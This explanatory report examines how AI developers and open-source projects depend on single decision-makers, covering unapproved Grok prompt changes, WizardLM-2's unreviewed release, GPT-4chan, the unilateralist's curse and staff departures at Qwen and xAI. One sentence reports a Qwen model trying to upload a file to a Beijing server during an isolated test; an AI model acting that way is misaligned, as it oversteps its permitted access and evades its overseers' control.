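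Z.ai and its Chinese competitor MiniMax are publicly listed, which requires them to disclose more. A prospectus normally names the directors and includes a warning to investors that the business depends on its founders and senior researchers. Almost every technology company gives this warning, so readers learn little from it about any one company. The warning also concerns losing people who are valuable to the business, and they may not be the people who decide whether a model is safe.

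### Mistral's objection

The French company Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. It argued that businesses that download its models decide how to adapt and run them, and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

This argument is reasonable for safeguards on live systems, because a business that runs its own copy of a model controls the filters around it. It does not apply to the release itself. Even if users get more control over a model, Mistral still makes the most important decision, which is whether to publish the weights, and a customer who thinks that was a mistake cannot reverse it. If secret decisions by a few companies are a danger, that is also a reason for Mistral to publish who approves its own releases.

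### Volunteer projects

Even less is known about who makes decisions in volunteer projects. The index does not cover any, and the American state laws that require safety frameworks apply only to large developers. The main remaining source of evidence is Hugging Face, where most model repositories have a single contributor.

When one person publishes a model from a personal account, it is usually clear that the account's owner decides whether to release it. The owner also has the password and probably knows the model better than anyone else. If the account shows only a pseudonym, outsiders know that one person is in charge but not who it is. The repository is also unlikely to show whether the owner asked a friend to test the model first.

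In larger volunteer groups, it is harder to tell who decides. About 20 of BLOOM's many volunteers had some access to its model repository, but the commit history does not show which of them, if any, could have refused to publish the model.

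## What goes wrong when one person decides unchecked

When only one or two people can make a decision, there may be nobody else who can notice a mistake. At the twelve-person developer, one person can publish a model or loosen a filter without anyone else checking. This problem can arise even when nobody is irreplaceable, because sometimes several people can each make a change that nobody else sees first.

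Most of the public cases came to light because outsiders noticed something odd. Mistakes that nobody noticed are missing, so the cases are weak evidence of how often one person's unchecked decision goes wrong, but they show how checks fail.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a developer gives its chatbot before each conversation, so a change to it can affect every user at once. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found a new line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources which mention that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, spreads misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".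 Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt and catch the problem. This is only partly convincing, because outsiders caught the change only after it was live, and nothing inside xAI had stopped one employee from making it. The remark about culture suggests that xAI was relying on its staff to know when to ask.

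Somebody changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began telling people about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed a change that broke its internal policies, and did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as admitting that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

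xAI promised three fixes, which VentureBeat quotes from its statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) was sceptical of xAI's account and suspected deliberate political steering. Both changes matched views that Musk had expressed in public or protected him from criticism, but the article had no direct evidence that he or any other executive ordered either one. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a change made by one disobedient employee from an approved change that the company later disowns, and only xAI has the records that could show which happened.

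The Decoder also pointed out that a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without editing its system prompt, for example by training the model further. In tests in April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for openness about these other methods too.

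Publishing the prompts was the easiest promise to keep, and xAI did it within days. It lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but only if it is in the prompt, and usually only after the change. They cannot easily check the other two promises. Covering every hour of the week takes several shifts of staff, which is a lot for a company whose AI safety team had two or three people for most of that year.

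Compulsory review also does little about changes that the company's leaders want. Newsday reported that the prompts xAI published in May already told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described new instructions to assume that media viewpoints are biased. This time xAI itself had made the change. A reviewer can stop a colleague from acting alone, but is in a much weaker position when the instruction comes from the company's owner.

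### WizardLM-2 and the forgotten test

Even at a company as large as Microsoft, a research team released a model without the required approval. In April 2024, the team, at Microsoft Research Asia, published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted them a few hours later. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot. The board tests whether a model can do harmful things, such as produce violent or disturbing content.

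In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the WizardLM team said it had not released a model for months, was "unfamiliar with the new release process" and had accidentally missed the toxicity test. Microsoft says it set up a review board with OpenAI in 2021 and used it to review models including GPT-4. But the WizardLM team could publish without the board, so the rule worked only if the team remembered it.

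Microsoft achieved little by deleting the weights of WizardLM-2. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. OctoAI, a company that ran models for other businesses, had put the model online before Microsoft withdrew it, and then did its own toxicity test.

The harm was probably small. WizardLM-2 was a further-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B, which anyone could already download, and the test the team had missed was for offensive output, not for help with weapons or hacking. But the same mistake with a more dangerous model could not have been undone either. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, so it is unclear whether the company has since made it impossible to publish a model without the board's approval.

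### OceanGate, a start-up outside AI

Outsiders know little about what happened inside xAI or Microsoft, but far more about OceanGate, an American start-up whose submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic on 18 June 2023. All five people aboard died, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) attributes the loss mainly to poor engineering, testing and maintenance, but it also describes how Rush came to control nearly every decision.

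Rush was OceanGate's chief executive and main pilot, and several employees also regarded him as the safety officer. He could therefore set the limits for a dive and judge whether it was within them. The company's safety manual provided for a director of safety, but the investigators could not find out who, if anyone, held the job. The manual also required the company to cancel a dive after three serious safety problems. The investigators found no dive cancelled under this rule, and people who had worked there left it to Rush to score the problems.

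The mission director had formal authority to cancel a dive. In July 2021, when Titan was about 3,800 metres down, the motors that released its weights failed. The mission director repeatedly gave instructions to drop the whole weight tray so that the vessel could rise. Rush overruled him because there was no spare tray and losing one could disrupt later expeditions. He proposed waiting on the sea floor for up to 24 hours, until metal parts corroded and released the emergency weights. The crew eventually shed weights without losing the tray.

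OceanGate also got rid of people who objected. In January 2018 its director of marine operations inspected the first Titan hull and raised safety concerns. At a meeting about them, Rush told him his approach was "fundamentally opposite" to the one Rush wanted, and the company fired him soon afterwards. CBS News reports that he complained to the US workplace safety regulator and that OceanGate sued him for breaching a confidentiality agreement. The Coast Guard calls the regulator's failure to investigate promptly a missed opportunity.

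In 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve the same hull for a Titanic expedition because sensor data suggested structural problems. An inspection then found a large crack. His refusal blocked the expedition, and OceanGate fired him too. A later director of engineering left in early 2023 because he thought the company was compromising safety too much. Rush kept the post vacant for that year's dives, although he knew of worrying sensor readings from the second hull. The Coast Guard concludes that someone in that post might have stopped the expedition or warned the board.

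The board had six members and met regularly, but Rush controlled most of what it heard. One member, a retired Coast Guard admiral, could not remember anyone objecting to a plan at a meeting. He also told the investigators that he had no expertise in marine regulation, although OceanGate had advertised him as having it.

One engineer's veto can work. At OceanGate in 2019, an engineer's refusal kept a submersible with a cracked hull from diving to the Titanic. But the CEO, Stockton Rush, could fire that engineer and leave the post unfilled when it later became vacant, and by 2023 nobody had the veto.

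OceanGate has since wound down, and investigators believe that Rush would probably have faced criminal charges had he survived, according to Michigan Public (2025). Sea Technology's *USCG Report* notes that the Coast Guard made 17 recommendations, including stronger oversight of submersibles.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. OceanGate decided before each dive whether to go ahead, so it had many chances to stop, whereas a developer publishes a model's weights once. Titan's passengers signed a waiver that mentioned death nine times, but people harmed by a released model usually haven't accepted the danger. Rush also risked his own life, which the founder of an AI company rarely does by releasing a model.

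Evidence about a hull is also easier to interpret than evidence about an AI model. Submersible builders had established standards and outside certifiers, and a crack in a hull is clearly a defect. Tests for dangerous capabilities are newer and more ambiguous, so an AI founder could overrule a safety engineer in good faith and even turn out to be right. The Coast Guard investigated OceanGate because people had died. Many founders overrule their staff without causing a disaster, so the OceanGate case alone cannot show how risky it is to do so.

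### GPT-4chan and a publisher who needed no approval

Unlike Rush, someone who publishes a model from a personal account may have nobody to get around. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained the open-weight model GPT-J on several years of posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and other hatred. He named the result GPT-4chan. According to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022), Kilcher then ran bots that posed as people on the same board and wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. On 3 June he released a video about the experiment and made the model available on Hugging Face.

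Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before publishing the model. The company could not yet restrict who downloaded a model, and it let the release go ahead. One of its staff later admitted that they should probably have asked him to wait. Running the bots was a separate decision. According to Fortune (2022), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company would probably have tried to discourage that experiment if Kilcher had asked.

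After other researchers objected, Hugging Face quickly released a feature for restricting access, then disabled access to GPT-4chan altogether. By then, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford led hundreds of researchers in signing a statement condemning Kilcher's use of the bots. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories' employers.

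Kilcher called the project a prank and asked critics for a concrete example of harm. He argued that users of that board expected bots and vile language, that existing models could produce the same text, and that he had not released the bots' code. Kurenkov replied that a ready-made model still saves work for anyone who wants to automate hate speech. He also noted that Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for the model, as he did for records of the bots' conversations.

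Kilcher is right that nobody had documented a specific injury, and the extra risk may have been small. But emailing the model to researchers on request would have kept most of its research value with much less risk, and a colleague whose job was to look for problems might well have suggested it. Kurenkov found no written discussion of harms or ethics in the project's public chat group, though he acknowledged people could have discussed them by voice. Advice alone might not have stopped Kilcher, who seems to have expected the criticism and gone ahead anyway.

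### Connor Leahy's decision not to publish

Connor Leahy was in a similar position three years earlier and made the opposite choice. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared misuse. Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, set out to reproduce it. He estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that the work took about 200 hours and €600–800, plus a lot of free computing power from Google. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

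Leahy also published a long essay defending the plan and asked readers to argue with it. OpenAI staff talked to him for about an hour, which gave him a lot to think about but did not change his mind. He was persuaded by a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. The argument that convinced him was more about future models than GPT-2. Someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. Leahy still agreed with most of his essay, but he decided not to publish his model.

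The discussion also exposed Leahy's mistaken assumption that his copy was roughly as good as the original. With OpenAI's help he learned that it was much worse, as he reported in *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019). On one standard test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109.5. He had let his training and test data mix, used measures whose mathematics he did not understand, and taken his sample texts from a half-trained version. He admitted that he had got cold feet and acted rashly.

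In this case the error made the model look more dangerous than it was. A lone developer could just as easily make the opposite error and publish a dangerous model, believing it was harmless.

Leahy's decision shows that consultation can change an outcome, but several things made that easier. He set a date weeks ahead, explained his reasons in public and invited objections. He had no investors or customers waiting. Learning that the model was weak also made publishing less tempting. He wrote, however, that this had at first made him more inclined to release the model, because most of the safety worries had gone.

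His restraint kept a copy of GPT-2 from the public only briefly, because two master's students with no experience of language models soon built and released their own. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they argued that withholding their model made little sense when so many people could build one, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November, as the last step of a planned staged release. In 2022, Kurenkov judged that GPT-2 had not caused harm, so the students' decision may well have been fine.

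### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy could decide only for himself, and it took only one other team to make a copy public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations like this, where several people can each do something that affects everyone. It happens if any one of them goes ahead, so whoever judges it most favourably determines the outcome, even if everybody else thinks it is a bad idea.

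The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that *n* developers are able to release one. Each of them wrongly decides to release with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

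1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, the chance grows quickly with the number of developers.

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one wrongly does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The 5% is an illustration. Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a model in which each person's estimate of the benefit equals the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance of a harmful release is about 50%.

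If twenty employees at a company can each change a live prompt without review, it takes only one overconfident employee to make a bad change. This is roughly what happened at xAI in February 2025, if Babuschkin's account is accurate.

The formula treats errors as independent, but developers read the same research and use similar tests. If all twenty always reached the same judgement, the chance would stay at 5%, so with partly shared errors it lies between 5% and 64%. The formula also leaves out self-interest. A developer that will gain money or attention from a release has a reason to overrate its benefits, which makes *p* larger. Finally, the formula treats the harm as the same whoever acts, although a copy from a famous laboratory would probably spread further than one from a student.

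Requiring a second person's approval at each developer could greatly reduce mistaken releases. If two people had to agree to a release, and each was independently wrong 5% of the time, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. The chance of at least one mistaken release across twenty developers would fall from 64% to about 5%. Real colleagues share information and blind spots, so the true improvement would be smaller. This calculation also doesn't show how often second approvers catch errors in practice.

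Requiring more people to agree also has a drawback. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block something good. If twenty people must all approve a useful release, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it goes ahead. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

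### The proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, as Leahy did. But rival companies may be unwilling to share, they may not know who else could release a similar model, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. People can also still disagree after hearing everything.

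Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking, before acting, what it would mean if they were the most optimistic person in the group, and acting only if the benefit still looks large enough. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people able to act, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it rises to 1. Developers cannot put such exact numbers on a release, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that few people could follow this method precisely. Even so, if everyone else who could have released a system has chosen not to, a small developer should take that seriously as evidence.

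People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do. They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In simulations with five people, a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value. Biologists similarly agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle safety rules together. Leahy's choice is another example, since he deferred to other people's concerns while still believing most of his own argument.

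All three remedies work fully only if everyone follows them. If twenty developers agree to a vote, they gain little if a twenty-first ignores the result, and there is no obvious way to hold someone who publishes anonymously on Hugging Face to it.

Another objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record favours people who act without permission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped.

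The objection is a good argument against requiring everyone to conform always, and for protecting whistleblowers. It is weaker when applied to releasing a model's weights. Ellsberg's colleagues would probably never have agreed to the leak, but a developer can wait a month for other people's objections and still publish, as Leahy could have done on 1 July.

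## What happens when the key person leaves a company

Even a careful decision-maker protects a company only while they work there. When a key person leaves, the company can lose their authority to decide, their unwritten knowledge, their access to systems and their standing to say no. Standing means that colleagues, and above all the founder, take the person's objections seriously. People usually earn it by having been right before, and a successor does not get it with the job title.

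### What the company notices, and when

A company usually notices a gap in authority by its next release, and missing access within days if people use the login every week. But if the founder of the twelve-person developer left, the company might not discover that nobody else could revoke credentials until somebody stole one. The founder's own login might also keep working after they left.

Lost knowledge is hard to notice because the tests still run without the person who wrote them. For example, a company might test each model on 100 dangerous questions and stop the release if the model answers more than 20% correctly. The safety engineer knows that the marking software wrongly fails every answer to 30 of the questions, so the engineer always leaves them out. After the engineer resigns, the next model answers 18 of the other 70 questions correctly, which is 26% and should stop the release.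 The successor, unaware of the fault, divides 18 by 100 and reports a pass at 18%. The founder receives the usual one-page summary and has no reason to question it.

Knowledge of past trade-offs can be lost in the same way. For example, the engineer might have agreed in March to loosen a filter on condition that only paying customers could use the model. In September, someone proposes a free version. The code still contains the looser setting, but nobody still at the company remembers the condition.

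If a key person's replacement has less standing in the company, this shows only at the next disagreement, and often not even then, because unspoken objections leave no record. A new safety engineer may see the same problem as the old one did but decide, three weeks into the job, not to fight the founder over it.

The number of people who leave is a poor measure of what a company loses. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 marks 10 of its nearly 300 authors as having left, according to the news site TechNode. That is about 3%, but TechNode also cites a Chinese newspaper's count of at least five core researchers who have left since mid-2025, from areas such as base models and reasoning. Liang, who probably holds most of the authority at DeepSeek, has stayed.

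People also tend to leave together. The earlier estimate of how often the twelve-person developer could handle an incident treated absences as independent, but a quarrel or a rival's job offers can lead a key person and the obvious replacement to leave in the same week.

### The Qwen departures of March 2026

Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, but a fairly small team inside it builds the Qwen models. KrASIA (2026), translating a report by 36Kr, puts the core team at slightly more than 100 people, compared with close to 2,000 in the equivalent group at ByteDance. The team had published the weights of more than 400 models since 2023. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down* (2026) adds that other developers had made over 180,000 models from them.

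Lin Junyang had led the technical work of Alibaba's Qwen team since 2022. The team published four small models on 2 March 2026, and he resigned the next day. Shortly after midnight in Beijing, he wrote on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." The news surprised Alibaba's management and his colleagues, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr. By midday, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was answering the team's questions at an emergency meeting.

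Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left on the same day as Lin. In post-training, a developer teaches a model how to respond to people, including which requests to refuse, so his departure may have mattered more for safety than Lin's. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* also lists Kaixin Li, who had worked on Qwen3.5, among the departures and reports that several younger researchers quit that day.

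Hui Binyuan, who led the coding models, is also on The Decoder's list, but Geopolitechs and Recode China AI both report that he had already left for Meta in January and that Lin had then taken over the coding models. If so, the coding models lost both Hui and his replacement in about two months. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit*, count Lin as the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year.

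Nobody has confirmed why Lin left, and none of these accounts describes a dispute about safety. Most of them link his departure to a reorganisation. Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba research unit that includes the Qwen team, planned to split the team by function and merge its parts with other groups in the lab. Lin would have managed less, and he had argued for a year that the stages of training should be more closely integrated. His team had also started building image, speech and robotics models that overlapped with other teams' work, and some executives reportedly regarded Qwen3.5 as half-finished. Alibaba's leaders told staff that the plan was an expansion and not a political fight, though the head of personnel admitted that the company had explained it badly.

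The plan would have divided Lin's responsibilities among several people, making Qwen less dependent on him, whether or not that was its purpose. But it seems to have helped drive him out before anyone had taken over those responsibilities. A small developer that tries to reduce its dependence on one person could also lose that person before others have taken over their work, particularly if the person first hears of the plan as a demotion.

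Alibaba probably lost little formal authority when Lin left. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, ran Tongyi Lab both before and after the departure. On 5 March the company announced a task force under Zhou, Wu and the group's chief technology officer. The Decoder credits Lin with shaping the policy of publishing weights, but an AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) cites insiders who credit Zhou with defining it. The digest gets some dates wrong. Whichever account is right, someone at Alibaba could still approve or refuse a release immediately after Lin left.

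Lin's knowledge was harder to replace. Staff expected Zhou Hao, a former Google DeepMind researcher, to take over post-training, but he had joined Alibaba only in January, and his exact role was still under discussion on the day of the meeting. Recode China AI reports that when the question of Lin's return came up, the head of personnel replied that the company puts nobody on a pedestal. That principle is sound if a company has already prepared a replacement.

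### What later Qwen releases show

Qwen's later releases do not suggest that the departures set it back by at least six months to a year, which one investor had told 36Kr could happen. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August, five months after the resignations. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the model scored 58 on a common index of benchmarks, against 47 for Qwen3.7-Max, and ranked second among open-weight models. But Alibaba built it from Qwen3.5, so the new team was still drawing on work from Lin's time. Nobody can know how good the model would have been had he stayed.

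Wu had also promised to keep publishing weights, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported. Alibaba has kept this promise for its smaller models but mostly not for its largest.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before August | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| Before August | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
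| August | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, but for text only |
| August | Qwen3.8-27B | Open |
| November | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also in The Batch, describes the earlier releases as part of a shift from open to closed models. Lin's exit does not readily explain that shift, because Alibaba had kept every Max model except Qwen3.8-Max closed since the line began in January 2025, when he still led the team's technical work. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the November model with earlier, open flagships, though Qwen3.8-Max is the only Max model that fits that description. Anyone can modify the most recent release and use it commercially; TechNode covered it on 4 December in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

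There is less evidence on safety. When The Batch reviewed Qwen3.8-Max in August, Alibaba had published the weights but no technical report or model card, a document that describes a model and often its safety tests. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that another open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. According to Stan, Alibaba removed data meant to improve offensive hacking skills from Qwen4-Max's training and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

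None of this can be traced to the people who left. Lin and Yu might have missed the upload problem too, and documentation often arrives late at companies where nobody has resigned. The safety training for Qwen4-Max suggests that somebody at Alibaba still had the authority and knowledge to change how its models learn. Lin did not return. *Former Alibaba Qwen AI model leader founds new AI company* (Fung, 2026) reports that in August he announced a new company, Pragmatik Labs, backed by investors including Tencent.

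### The xAI departures

It was clear within two days who was in charge at Alibaba, but outsiders still do not know who took over responsibility for safety at xAI, which lost far more of its leaders.

Three senior people who oversaw safety and Grok's behaviour at xAI announced in December 2025 that they were leaving. On 10 February 2026 Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led both research and safety, announced his departure, a day after Tony Wu, the co-founder in charge of the reasoning team. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted Musk among the twelve founders and reported that six had left by then. One of the six was Igor Babuschkin, who had publicly explained the first unapproved change to Grok's prompt. The company had also lost its general counsel within the previous year. By 28 March all eleven founders other than Musk had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly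 left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026).

Musk reorganised the company the day after Ba's announcement. Oreskovic (2026), in *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus*, lists four groups, one each for the Grok chatbot and voice, video, coding, and a project to build AI agents. Musk said the change would make xAI faster and had "required parting ways with some people". In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026).

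None of the four groups is a safety group, though that alone proves little, since a company can place safety staff inside its product teams. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, an article from The Verge, quotes a former employee as saying that safety is "a dead org" at the company. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports another former employee's claim that Musk wanted the model less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship. Both accounts come from The Verge's reporting, so they are not independent, and people who have just left a company may judge it harshly. However, the accounts are consistent with the earlier report that the safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

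Some replacements are public. In June, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service took over the team of several hundred experts who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). But that team teaches Grok subjects such as finance and science, and the appointment does not show who took over Ba's safety duties. xAI's safety framework does not show this either, because it does not name its "risk owners" and xAI would not have had to revise it even if all of them had left.

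*Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in June 2026. Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. If his allegations are true, xAI lost someone willing to object and gave the remaining staff a reason to keep quiet.

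The departures are a poor explanation for Grok's best-known failures. Both unapproved prompt changes happened in the first half of 2025, when Babuschkin and Ba were still at xAI. The wave of sexualised images began before Ba left. It followed the three announcements in December, but xAI's safety team was already tiny by then, and the same leadership decisions could have caused both the images and the resignations.

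Ba's job also combined research and safety, two roles that a company might prefer to separate. OpenAI, a much larger developer, moved towards the same arrangement in July 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive over both research and safety would replace its head of safety. Someone who runs research has the standing to delay a model, but also wants it to succeed. At a company with few other safety staff, that person's resignation would also leave both roles empty.

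### When a larger company hires the founders

Sometimes a larger company hires a start-up's founders and many of its staff and pays to license its technology, while the start-up carries on without them. People still use the product, but those who understood it best now work elsewhere.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi. It also hired most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. The departing founders were Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Sean White became Inflection's chief executive, so authority passed to a named person at once, and the company turned towards business customers. It is much less clear who took over the testing of Inflection's models. Most of the people who had built those models were already working at Microsoft when Inflection signed the Seoul commitments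 to assign responsibility for safety two months later.

In August 2024 Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, whose users, many of them teenagers, talk to invented characters. Google hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of some 130 staff, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion. Character.AI's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. The company announced that it would rely more on other developers' models, so it needed to know less about training a model from scratch and more about testing and filtering models it hadn't built.

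More is known about safety duties at Character.AI than at Inflection. In October 2024, Character.AI announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy over the previous six months. So at least two people other than the founders held safety posts soon after the deal, but the announcement did not make clear whether either could overrule the chief executive.

That same month, the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued Character.AI. The boy had died in February, when the founders were still running the company. They left six months later, so their departure could not have caused his death.

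In both deals, the larger company hired staff and obtained a licence, while the start-up kept the product and the duty to make it safe. The founders may still be reachable, but they now work for another company, perhaps on a competing product, so the start-up cannot count on their help in an emergency.

### What studies of deaths and hospital stays add

These cases cannot show what a departure causes, because people often leave when a company is already in trouble or changing course. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying deaths and illnesses, whose timing usually has little to do with how the business is doing.

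*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2013) uses Norwegian records of more than 500 entrepreneurs who died, and compares their firms before and after the death with similar firms whose founders lived. On average, a founder's death reduced sales by about 60% and employment by about 17%, and the damage lasted. The effects did not differ significantly between smaller and larger firms. They were stronger when the founder had more education and skill, as founders of AI developers usually do.

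A founder's death probably does more damage than a resignation. The company gets no notice and can no longer ask the founder questions, and the founder's shares may pass to relatives who do not want to run a business. But a resignation can be worse in other ways, because the founder can take colleagues along or start a competitor.

Temporary absence can also reduce a company's profits and investment. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied Danish firms whose chief executives went into hospital. They compared the same firm under the same chief executive with and without a hospital stay, so differences between good and bad managers could not explain the result. Profitability and investment both fell significantly during hospital stays. The effect was larger in growing firms and in industries that depend on skilled staff, and both descriptions fit small AI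 developers.

Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. Perhaps colleagues could cover for them but not for the chief executive, or perhaps they mattered less to that year's profits. If the second explanation is right, the result doesn't show that a company could safely lose an executive who ran its safety tests.

Both studies are good evidence that an organisation can depend heavily on one person, and that even a short absence can do real harm. Neither measured safety, and most of the firms made no decisions comparable to a model release. Sales and profits could even rise as safety got worse. If the safety engineer at the twelve-person developer resigned and the founder released the next model a month early without proper tests, that year's sales would probably go up.

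## What happens when an open-source project rests on one maintainer

The maintainer of an open-source project, the person who accepts changes and publishes new versions, is often a volunteer. When a volunteer maintainer leaves, the project has no paid job to advertise, unlike a company that loses its safety engineer. Users have no contract with the maintainer and may take months to notice the departure.

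Reliance on a single maintainer affects small AI developers even if they publish no code, because they build on other people's. The twelve-person developer's safety tests probably rely on several free packages (ready-made pieces of code), and its paid service on many more. If one of those packages has a single maintainer, the company depends on someone it has never met. That maintainer may stop working or carry on while exhausted, and an attacker may win their trust or steal their account.

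### When the maintainer stops

Many companies use Kubernetes, a free system for running software across many machines. For years, Ingress NGINX was one of the most popular ways to direct outside traffic to that software. In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that it would retire Ingress NGINX in March 2026, after which nobody would fix new security holes in it. The project said that for years only one or two people had developed it, working in the evenings and at weekends. Even their earlier announcement that they planned to wind it down and build a replacement had brought little help.

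Many large companies with money and engineers relied on Ingress NGINX, and each could hope that another would help. The retirement did give them four months' notice. Installed copies kept working afterwards, so a company that ignored the announcement would see no difference until somebody found a new security flaw.

In 2023, a Hugging Face user known as TheBloke compressed thousands of other people's open-weight models so that they would run on home computers, and many hobbyists usually got new models from his page. His uploads ended in early 2024. Other volunteers soon took over the work, since the conversion tools were public and the process was much the same for each model. His files stayed online, but nobody updated his copy of a model if its original developer later corrected it.

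TheBloke had as little help as the maintainers of Ingress NGINX, but he was easier to replace. Anyone could learn to convert a model in an afternoon, while fixing a security hole in a large program takes somebody who already understands it.

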